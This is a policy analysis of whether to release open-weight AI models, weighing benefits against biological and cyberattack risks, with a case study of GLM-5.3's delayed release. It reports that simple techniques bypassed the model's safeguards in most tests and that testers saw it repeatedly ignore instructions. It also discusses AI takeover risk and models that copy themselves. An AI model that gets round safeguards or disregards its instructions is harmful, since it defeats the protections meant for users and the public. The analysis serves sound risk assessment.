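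## Comparing benefits and harms on one scale

Estimates of a release's benefits are mostly in dollars, while estimates of its dangers are mostly in attacks or deaths. Economists usually compare such things by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, which gives the expected value. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1 million, for example, has an expected cost of $10,000.

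For an open release, the comparison is:

*Net value = (added benefit per year × years brought forward) − added expected harm over the same period*

- The added benefit per year is what science and the economy gain from the open weights beyond what people could get from existing models or a controlled service.
- The years brought forward are the time between the release and the date when an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared anyway.
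- The added expected harm is the marginal risk in dollars. For each kind of harm, the assessor multiplies the increase in its probability by the damage it would do, adds up the results, and subtracts any harm that the release would help defenders prevent.

An epidemic that begins during the period counts in full, even if most of the deaths come later.

Governments convert deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), up from $13.7 million the previous year. The department updates the figure for prices and incomes.

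### A worked example

Suppose open weights for a new model would be worth $2.5 billion a year and would arrive six months before an equally capable open model. Both numbers are invented, and the first is generous, since Nagle and Yue estimate that all open models together saved their users at most $1.23 billion in 2025.

The added benefit is $2.5 billion × 0.5, or $1.25 billion. Dividing that by $14.2 million per life gives 88 lives, so the release breaks even if it adds 88 expected deaths over the six months. For an attack that would kill a million people, the release breaks even if it raises the probability of the attack by 0.009 percentage points, or about one chance in 11,000. For an attack that would kill 10,000 people, the break-even increase is 0.9 percentage points.

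No laboratory trial or hacking test can measure a change as small as one in 11,000. The trial with 153 novices was too small to reliably detect even a doubling in their odds of completing the core tasks. But the calculation shows what supporters of this release have to believe about the worst attacks, and they can explain why they believe it.

A two-week delay would cost about $96 million, equivalent to 7 lives at $14.2 million each. A two-week safety test is therefore worth its cost if it prevents at least 7 expected deaths, which it would do by reducing the probability of the million-death attack by about 1 in 150,000. A three-month delay would cost $625 million, equivalent to 44 lives, and the developer could not make up the lost time later because its competitor's release date would stay the same. If the model would help doctors save patients, the estimate of benefits should value those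 lives at the same $14.2 million each.

### Which inputs decide the result

An assessor can find out which uncertainties matter most by changing one input at a time and leaving the others at their best guesses. Suppose the developer in the example thinks the release would raise the yearly chance of the million-death attack by 0.01 percentage points. Over six months that adds 50 expected deaths, a harm valued at $710 million, so the release has a net value of $540 million. The low and high values in the table are also illustrative, but the ranges are wider for inputs that experts disagree about more.

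| Input | Best guess | Low value | Net value at the low value | High value | Net value at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added benefit per year | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion | −$0.46 billion | $10 billion | +$4.3 billion |
| Time brought forward | 6 months | 2 months | +$0.18 billion | 12 months | +$1.1 billion |
| Value of a statistical life | $14.2 million | $1 million | +$1.2 billion | $20 million | +$0.25 billion |
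| Added chance of the attack per year | 0.01 points | 0.001 points | +$1.2 billion | 1 point | −$70 billion |
| Deaths if the attack happens | 1 million | 10,000 | +$1.2 billion | 30 million | −$20 billion |

The benefit and the harm are both proportional to the time brought forward, so changing it affects the size of the net result but not whether it is a gain or a loss. This would not hold if attackers needed many months to prepare, because a short head start might then give them very little, while honest users would benefit from the first day.

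A mistake about the benefit can turn a gain into a loss, but the loss can't exceed the expected harm of $710 million. Mistakes about the attack can cost tens of billions of dollars. A developer whose model might help with mass killing should therefore work harder on estimating the chance and size of the worst attacks than on refining its market forecast. For a model with no such ability, both are close to zero, so the benefit determines the decision.

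### Forecasts of biological attacks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey on how much AI could raise the chance of a deadly epidemic. The survey covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

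Most experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. If the forecast was right, the risk had already risen. Yet when the institute later surveyed a different mix of 77 experts and forecasters, their median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The two groups may have held different views, but the result is a reason not to treat the 1.5% as a measurement.

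The later group also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more, which is 200 times as high. After the group learned that AI had not significantly helped novices in the laboratory trial, the median fell by 0.1 percentage points, to 0.2%. That fall is more than five times the yearly increase that would cancel the benefits in the worked example if the outbreak killed a million people. Parry and colleagues also found that the forecasts moved closer together after people saw the trial's results and each other's estimates.

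In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) directly estimated deaths from attacks by individuals or very small groups, assuming that future AI gives them substantial help with both laboratory work and planning. Without new safeguards, yearly deaths would rise from about 2,000 to about 14,000. The added 12,000 deaths would amount to roughly $100 billion at Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life, or $170 billion at the current Transportation figure. The median estimates from eleven reviewers, six of them subject experts, rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

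Righetti's range for the scenario with AI is wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, mainly because nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack or how deadly the worst epidemics would be. The 14,000 figure is the median of many simulated runs, but an expected-value calculation needs the average. A few runs with huge death tolls pull the average well above the median, so the expected number of added deaths is probably higher than 12,000.

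These forecasts estimate the effect of a capability becoming available at all. They can't be applied unchanged to a single release, because other open models may already provide much of the same help. In the first survey, experts also considered a world in which half of non-experts could make influenza virus with the help of AI. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% without new protections, and at 0.4% if the best models had to stay closed and have safeguards against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The experts judged these measures together, so the 0.85-percentage-point reduction overstates what closed weights alone would achieve.

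### Greenblatt's argument for accepting the risk

The best-known attempt to compare the benefits and harms of dangerous open models on one scale is *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* by Ryan Greenblatt (2025), who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, an ability Anthropic had recently said it could not rule out in its closed model Claude Opus 4.

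Greenblatt estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only closed models with good safeguards had the ability. Most of this comes from a small added chance, "somewhat more than 0.1% per year", of a pandemic like Covid-19, which killed around 30 million people. An added chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a higher probability, deadlier pandemics, or both. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain and notes that a few early attacks might inspire others.

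At $1 million to $10 million per life, the yearly cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset it, releasing open weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same models only as a service would. Greenblatt doubts it would. The cost is 40 to 400 times the yearly benefit in the worked example. It is also at least four times the $24.8 billion that Nagle and Yue estimated all users could have saved in 2025 by switching to open models.

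Economic benefit alone is very unlikely to justify publishing a model that carries this much risk. The relevant comparison is with a closed version of the same model, which would provide much of the value. One study projects that open-source software will add about 2.2% to world output in the long run, and if open weights did the same, the gain could exceed even the highest estimate of the harm. But that figure covers an entire category of technology that firms can keep using for decades.

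Greenblatt nevertheless thinks such releases probably prevent more deaths than they cause, because they could reduce the larger danger that much more powerful AI systems later escape human control and kill most or all people. Safety researchers outside the big companies can do more with a model's weights than with access through a service, including studying versions of the model that never refuse requests. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do, which could lead to better preparation and make it harder for a small group to seize power with AI.

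The conclusion depends heavily on how large the later danger is. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. A year of open releases would save 100,000 lives by reducing those expected deaths by only one part in 16,000. If expected deaths from AI were instead 0.1% of humanity, or about eight million people, the releases would have to prevent more than 1% of them to save as many lives, which is far harder to believe.

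An effect as small as one part in 16,000 could also easily be a harm instead of a benefit. Greenblatt accepts that open weights help outsiders make AI more powerful, which would probably increase the later danger. He does not try to prove that the benefit to safety research is larger, so the argument depends on a judgement about which of two very uncertain effects is bigger.

Several other premises could change the result:

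- Outside researchers must lack a good alternative. If companies gave them much better access to closed models, open weights would add less. They would also add less if researchers could do most of the work on small models that pose little biological danger.
- Governments and companies must handle later risks badly enough for outside research to matter. Greenblatt would probably not accept the cost in lives if they could be relied on.
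- The models must not be too capable. Greenblatt expects open releases to become harmful once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or copy themselves and survive without human help. Models that greatly speed up weapons research would probably also be too dangerous.

Greenblatt calls these releases "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit and does not campaign for them, but also advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against them. Greenblatt thinks a company would be acting aggressively if it published such a model, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

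Two months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. In a post on the model's biological test results, Greenblatt estimated that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation but still save lives in the long term. This estimate is much lower than 100,000 partly because other developers had already published similar models. Greenblatt also put the chance that gpt-oss had reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk at only 25%. Redwood had an interest in the outcome because Greenblatt expected the model to help its research.

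Some readers rejected even the lower estimate. One argued that the model did well on benchmarks but was too unreliable to pose any real danger. Another, who had worked in a biology lab, said that written tests don't measure physical skills such as handling samples without contaminating them. Both objections concern the added chance of an attack, the input that most affected the results in the table above.

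### The value of waiting

An ordinary expected-value calculation can favor releasing a model too early, because it leaves out what the developer might learn by waiting. Economists identified this problem in environmental decisions. A government that dams a wild valley cannot restore it later, but one that waits can still build the dam next year. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that keeping such a choice open has a value of its own, called quasi-option value, even for someone who is not risk-averse.

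Suppose the developer in the worked example thinks there is a 99% chance that its model is harmless and a 1% chance that it is dangerous enough to cause $100 billion of expected harm, or about 7,000 deaths. A two-week test would show which is true.

| Choice | If the model is harmless (99%) | If it is dangerous (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +$1.25 billion | −$98.75 billion | +$0.25 billion |
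| Test for two weeks, then release only if harmless | +$1.154 billion | $0 | +$1.142 billion |

Testing the model first is worth about $890 million more than releasing it immediately. An assessor who asked only whether the benefits of immediate release exceeded the harms would miss this and approve the release, because its net benefit is $250 million. The developer would do better to wait for the result even if the test took four months. A test that caught only half of dangerous models would still be worth a two-week delay.

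The OECD describes three conditions for quasi-option value: the outcome must be uncertain, the action must be irreversible, and the decision-maker must have an opportunity to learn more. Releasing weights openly always meets the second condition, but the third is not always met. A developer that delays a release without running new tests, asking outside experts or helping defenders prepare postpones the benefits and learns nothing. Once further testing is unlikely to change the decision, waiting longer has no quasi-option value.

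Delaying release can also cause irreversible losses. Patients who die before a medical model is released cannot benefit from it, and firms that build their systems around one closed supplier may never leave it. Any estimate of the value of waiting should include these losses.

### Limits on catastrophe

In an expected-value calculation, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people counts the same as the certain loss of a thousand. Many people reject that comparison because a society can recover from a thousand deaths but might not recover from a billion. The value of a statistical life does not settle the disagreement, because economists estimate it from what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, not from what they would pay to avoid the collapse of their society.

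For this reason, some proposals combine cost-benefit analysis with a fixed limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends rigorous cost-benefit analysis for decisions about releasing weights, but also argues that releasing models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. It gives expert-level virology ability as an example of a dangerous threshold. Tse and colleagues would suspend a release that crosses a "red line", their term for an unacceptable outcome, until the developer has reassessed it. They would also take society's defences into account, so the same model might be acceptable in a country that detects and contains outbreaks well and unacceptable elsewhere. Since anyone in the world can download the weights, the defences of the least prepared countries matter too.

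A limit also protects against biased estimates. In the worked example, a developer that wanted to publish could change the result by lowering its estimate of the probability of an attack from one in 5,000 to one in 20,000, and nobody could prove it wrong. A developer that sets a limit before it has a finished model to sell has less reason to choose numbers that favor release. Limits are also fairer to people who would bear the danger without sharing in the profits or having any say in the decision.

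The main drawback of a limit is that it can block releases that would prevent more deaths than they cause. If Greenblatt is right about later risks, for instance, a ban on models that help amateurs make biological weapons would lead to more deaths overall. Limits are also hard to define. A model may count as "capable" of helping to create a weapon because it answers expert questions, while beginners who use it still fail in the laboratory. A usable limit has to state which ability would block a model's release, what kind of person the model would have to help, and which test would show it.

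### How strong the evidence should be

Critics of precaution object that almost any technology looks unacceptable if someone multiplies a speculative probability by a million deaths. The guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce and the evidence reaches a minimum level of confidence.

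The AI Frontiers commentary was responding to what it saw as a pattern of American companies keeping their best models closed because of uncertain risks. OpenAI had published gpt-oss two days before its more capable closed model GPT-5, and Meta had delayed its largest open model, citing new safety concerns. The commentary compared this with restrictions on speech, groceries or electricity, which the public would not accept without specific evidence of harm. It also pointed out that others besides developers can prevent misuse, such as banks that block suspicious payments and DNA suppliers that refuse suspicious orders.

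The commentary would accept restrictions on technology that has no plausible lawful use. If necessary, it would also require developers of frontier models to have outsiders test them before release and to share the results with government testing centres. Developers could then publish a model with some uncertain risks, as long as someone had examined those risks.

A minimum standard of evidence is reasonable because speculative estimates are often too high, especially when they come from people who were searching for a danger. But uncertainty about a probability does not make it zero. If an assessor thinks the increase in the chance of an attack is equally likely to be zero or 0.02 percentage points, the expected increase is 0.01 points, the same as if the assessor were certain of a 0.01-point increase.

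Strong evidence can also come too late. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. For open weights, the conclusive data might be a catastrophe caused by a model that nobody can recall. *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the lack of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety.

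Some of the evidence that the commentary found missing is now available. In August 2025, the commentary stated that even the best models gave malicious actors only negligible advantages. In a government test in July 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network by itself. The evidence of hacking risk is now strong enough to meet a fairly demanding standard, although it remains unclear how much real damage open models cause. The evidence of biological weapons risk is weaker, since it consists mainly of knowledge tests, forecasts and a trial of older models.

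A decision-maker can require different levels of evidence for different restrictions. Delaying a release by two weeks sacrifices little and is reversible, so a worrying test result may be enough to justify it. A permanent restriction sacrifices much more and should need stronger evidence, such as repeated worst-case tests, a trial with the people most likely to benefit from the model's help, or a documented attack.

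### Concentration of power

Some benefits of openness are hard to put a value on. The most important is that open weights can keep a few companies or governments from controlling a technology that everyone else depends on. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers this the clearest argument for open models.

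A company that controls the best closed models can decide who uses them, set the price and refuse to let outsiders study how they work. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but argues that centralising access in the name of safety lets a handful of private companies decide which research can go ahead. AI Frontiers calls the result "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent essential tools from a few firms. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let people in poorer countries adapt frontier AI and give more groups influence over how to govern it.

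Open weights only partly reduce the concentration of power, because they mainly benefit companies, universities and governments that can afford the hardware to run the largest models. These organizations also depend on the original developer for the next model. AI Frontiers acknowledges that only a few well-funded firms may be able to build frontier models, and that those willing to share them may stop doing so.

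The greatest concentration of power might come from a model that nobody publishes. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) is most worried that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or deeply repress its own people. He writes that whether the government publishes the weights is irrelevant to this danger. Other countries could use open models to strengthen their defences, but a public model might not protect them from a somewhat stronger secret one.

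Commercial interests make these arguments harder to judge. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi writes that a variety of models could make power less concentrated and protect privacy, but that these interests seem to drive much of the debate.

Protection from concentrated power is a benefit of open release that has no market price, and people disagree about how much it is worth. It also comes from having many open models from independent developers, so an assessor can't easily assign a share of it to one release. Leaving it out because it has no price treats it as worthless, but treating it as infinitely valuable makes the calculation pointless, because it would then outweigh every danger.

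A better approach is to compare everything that has a price and then work out how much the unpriced benefit would have to be worth to change the decision. In the table of inputs, the release loses $460 million if the yearly benefit is only $0.5 billion. A regulator could reasonably approve it anyway if the model would give public agencies their first real alternative to two closed suppliers. If the release raised the chance of the attack by one percentage point a year, the regulator would have to value six months of greater independence at $70 billion to justify approval, the value of about 4,900 lives.

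The regulator should also count only the independence that this release adds. A sixth open model about as good as the other five does little to spread power and adds little danger. But if all five come from one country, the first comparable model from another country could matter a great deal to governments that do not want to depend on those models or on closed ones.

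## Choosing between full release, delay and restricted access

The benefits of a model may outweigh the harms under one form of release but not another. A model that is too dangerous to publish today may be safe to publish in six months, once software companies have fixed the flaws it can exploit. A biology model that should never be public may still be valuable to a few hundred approved scientists. Developers have tried several arrangements between secrecy and full publication since 2019.

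### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a passage of text, in February 2019. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, but it wrote more convincingly than earlier models. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November. It gave a few universities the larger versions early to study.

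OpenAI reported its findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). In surveys by Cornell University researchers, readers rated the credibility of the largest model's articles at 6.9 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.1 for the 355-million-parameter version. The last increase in size therefore added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the versions already public.

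The steps were useful because each version gave OpenAI evidence about the next, which it could not have collected by waiting nine months. But OpenAI did not fully control the schedule. In August 2019 two Brown University graduate students published their own version of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and after that OpenAI's delay did very little to limit access to such a model.

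OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by size, starting with the weakest version. Developers today more often give the finished model to a few testers or defenders before everyone else. This approach protects the public only as long as those first users don't share the model.

### Options between secrecy and publication

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report, later set out the options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which describes six of them:

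- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model.
- Gradual or staged: access widens over time.
- Hosted: people use the model only through the developer's own website or app.
- API: other programs can send requests to the model.
- Downloadable: people can get the weights.
- Fully open: people can get the weights, data and code.

Staged release is a schedule, so a developer can combine it with any level of access. Solaiman did not treat any option as safe in itself. Closed models concentrate power and shut out independent researchers, but a developer can't stop people from misusing an open model.

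In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed a general approach to the middle of this range, in which the developer lets people use a model without handing it over. The developer needs one set of controls to limit what people may do with the model and another to keep them from copying or altering it to get around those limits. An interface can offer much more than a chat window. For example, a researcher could send code to the developer's computers, run it on the model's internals and take away only the measurements, though few developers offer such thorough access.

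Controlled download gives approved users the model's weights, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3. This is better for science than access through an interface, but it depends on every recipient keeping the files secure. Meta tried it with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. A developer should therefore use controlled download only if it could tolerate the weights becoming public.

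*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) asked how much of the value of openness a developer could provide by other means. The paper argued that the risks of publishing some future models would probably outweigh the benefits, and proposed a substitute for each main benefit:

| Benefit of openness | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can find a model's faults | Deep access for auditors, paid attack testing and rewards for reporting flaws |
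| Research moves faster | Research interfaces, and funding for outside scientists |
| Control over AI is more widely shared | Public participation in decisions, and sharing of profits |

The substitutes for outside testing are the most convincing, because a capable auditor with full access can learn more than most people who download the weights. The substitutes for shared control are the least convincing, because a citizen who can vote on a company's policy still can't run the model without the company's permission. All the substitutes also need someone to fund and organise them, whereas a developer can publish weights in an afternoon. As with the estimate of scientific benefits, a decision-maker should count only the substitutes that exist or that someone has committed to provide.

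### How three frameworks restrict a release

Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, when it was the leading American developer of open-weight models. The framework describes specific catastrophes, such as an automated attack that takes over a well-protected company network, and bases decisions on how much a model would contribute to them. If a model would significantly help someone cause one of these catastrophes, Meta keeps it inside the company until the risk is lower. If the catastrophe would be possible only with the model, Meta stops developing the model.

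*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes tiers of openness that depend on how well a developer has demonstrated safety. Capable models could still be public, but only with credible evidence that people can effectively reduce the risks. Tse and colleagues published the newest of the three frameworks in November 2026.

| Framework | What triggers a restriction | Who decides | What happens next |
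|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Evidence that the model would significantly help cause a listed catastrophe | Senior managers at Meta | Meta keeps the model internal and reduces the risk, or stops development |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Lack of credible evidence that the model is safe to open | Outside evaluators set thresholds, developers apply them, and governments enforce them | The developer restricts or withholds the weights until the evidence improves |
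| Tse and colleagues | More danger than society can absorb | The developer, with internal review and outside audits | The developer picks a form of release from one of three zones |

Meta's framework and *Beyond the Binary* put the burden of proof on opposite sides. If nobody knows whether a model can help make a biological weapon, Meta's test allows the release because there is no evidence of significant help, while the tiered approach in *Beyond the Binary* blocks it because such help hasn't been ruled out. The evidence is incomplete in most serious cases, so this difference may matter more than the exact thresholds.

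*Beyond the Binary* also shows that a framework guarantees little when only the company that wrote it applies it. When Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025, it did not publish an assessment of them against its own framework, which did not commit the company to doing so. Outsiders could not tell whether Meta had followed its rules or how close the models had come to a threshold. The tiered approach would address this by giving outside evaluators a role, but no outside evaluator yet has the power to stop releases everywhere. If one company withholds a model because it considers it too dangerous, another can still release a similar one after very little testing.

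Meta has since written a successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Tse and colleagues cite it as a developer's admission that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are still immature. That is a reason to settle as much as possible before releasing the weights.

### Four dimensions and three zones

Tse and colleagues judge a release along four dimensions. Suppose a developer is considering a model that can write attacks on old hospital software:

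- Deployment environment: where people will run the model, and under what supervision. Anyone can run an open-weight model with no supervision at all.
- Threat source: who or what could cause the harm. Here it is mainly extortion gangs, though a careless user could also do damage.
- Enabling capability: the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights after changing them, rather than what the model does on the day of release.
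- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand the harm and recover. Here it depends on how quickly hospitals update their software and whether they keep usable backups.

The first three dimensions together determine the danger, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. The release crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that amount. If hospitals replaced the old software, releasing the same model could become acceptable.

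The developer then puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for copies that attackers have modified | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take extra measures | Restrict or stage the release, for example through vetted access, controlled download, or a service while testing continues |
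| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and reassess the model |

The yellow zone is the hardest to manage. Many of the measures that make a restricted release tolerable stop working once the weights are public, so a model should move from restricted access to full publication only when something has moved it into the green zone, not just because time has passed. For example, a safeguard may have withstood skilled attack, or the software the model can exploit may have been widely patched.

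The framework has no formula for combining the four dimensions and relies on an overall judgement instead. This avoids false precision, but two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones, and a developer in a hurry could choose the more convenient one. It would help to write down beforehand which test results would put a model in each zone.

Z.ai, which wrote the framework with Concordia AI, earns money from open-weight models and so has an interest in rules that its own releases can meet. The framework presents one of those releases, GLM-5.3, as an example of good practice. Its only source for that account is a statement Z.ai made on 14 August 2026, two weeks before it released the weights.

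### GLM-5.3: the announcement and the hold

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model was so good at hacking. The company said it would publish them in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards (Baptista and Chen, 2026). The table shows Z.ai's test results from the Reuters report and from the model card, the document that accompanies the weights.

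| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on a browser component | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in two hours, out of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws, but not at turning them into attacks. Its marginal risk, however, depends more on how it compares with other open-weight models. Kimi K3, which was already public, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, so GLM-5.3 was a large improvement for anyone who needed a model they could run privately.

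Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had its model practise security tasks to get better at finding flaws. But according to the model card, the model's hacking ability developed faster than Z.ai expected, and the largest gains were in building attacks.

The model card also shows that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. All of the improvement came from further training. In principle, another organisation with enough money and skill could have done the same with the public weights. To anticipate this, anyone running a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would have had to assume a very capable attacker.

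During the hold, selected security partners used GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) lists researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab among those who worked with Z.ai on testing. They found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS.

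Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. Such a programme can work on Z.ai's own service, but it can't restrict people who run the model themselves. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

Before the release, on 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the warning but suggests that the alarm may have been greater than the threat. It notes that Kimi K3 had failed to take full control of the target in any of its 41 ExploitBench tasks. That result was reassuring about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3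 did considerably better on the same test.

The same article reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT license. The article describes the full model's weights as still to come, so the smaller version was apparently public before the hold ended.

Z.ai published the full model's weights on 28 August. The license allows commercial use and fine-tuning, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026). It requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service. The review requirement may make large cloud companies more careful, but it does not apply to criminal gangs, which would ignore a license anyway.

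About nine days later, the model's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads. The number of users was probably much lower, since automated systems often download the same files repeatedly. By then, people had published 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones, so Z.ai could no longer have withdrawn the model.

### What testers found after the release

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to Fasano and colleagues, it rated the model the most capable open-weight model at hacking. They published Anthropic's own assessment on 29 September, in which GLM-5.3 built 50 working browser attacks in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which in April Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

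Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and found that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic concluded that weak safeguards were a major part of the danger.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and the results supported its decision to restrict Mythos Preview, so tests by groups with less at stake are a useful check. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This matches the improvement Z.ai reported.

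The security research company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though behind the leading closed models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a danger to honest users too.

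The finding about ability is therefore well supported. Anthropic's comparison of safeguards is less useful for judging the release, because an attacker who has the weights does not need clever prompts to get around them. CAISI had already warned in July, in its assessment of GLM-5.2, that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist such prompts. Stronger refusals would have stopped some casual misuse but not a determined group.

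Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an automated summary of a news report, adds that versions without safeguards were circulating by the end of September. It also reports that the smaller Flash version had built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40. If so, holding back only the larger model left a serious gap in protection.

### What the two weeks achieved

The hold gave defenders very little extra time. Even for Firefox, half of the security patches that Anthropic studied took 19 days or more to reach a release, so a company that learned of a flaw on the first day of the hold could easily have failed to release a patch before the hold ended. Users then have to install the patch. Suppose 1,000 companies are exposed to a flaw that already has a patch, and half of those still exposed install it each month. About 730 would still be exposed after a two-week hold,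 and about 200 after a ten-week hold. If only a tenth install it each month, about 950 would still be exposed after two weeks and 785 after ten.

In July, AISI, the British testing institute, described the capability lag between closed and open models as time for organisations with the best closed systems to prepare. Barry put that lag at six to seven months for hacking, so a two-week delay extends it by less than a tenth.

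Early access for security partners was more valuable, but little of that value came from the hold. Z.ai had already counted more than 2,400 flaws when it announced the model on 14 August. The partners could have continued this work whether the weights came out later that month or much later, and would have found and reported more flaws before attackers had the model.

Z.ai's extra safeguards also did little. Its systems for screening requests and monitoring the model's work don't cover private copies, and Anthropic's results suggest that the refusal training was easy to defeat. Z.ai had not claimed to remove the hacking ability itself.

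It is also unclear what the assessment could have changed. Z.ai announced an approximate release date before finishing the assessment, and neither the Reuters nor the Axios account mentions a result that would have led the company to keep the weights closed. If no result could have changed its decision to release them, the delay had no quasi-option value.

The strongest argument for Z.ai's delay is that it set a precedent. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons before. Concordia wrote the risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is not neutral. Competitors did face a similar choice soon afterwards, and Moonshot removed security material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in October. No public evidence shows that Z.ai's example influenced Moonshot.

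Withholding GLM-5.3's weights indefinitely would not have kept this level of ability away from attackers for long. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in British tests, on 4 November, 68 days after GLM-5.3. Moonshot might have been more cautious and released them later if GLM-5.3 had not already been public. Even a 68-day delay would have covered most of the October vulnerability wave, when software companies were struggling to issue patches.

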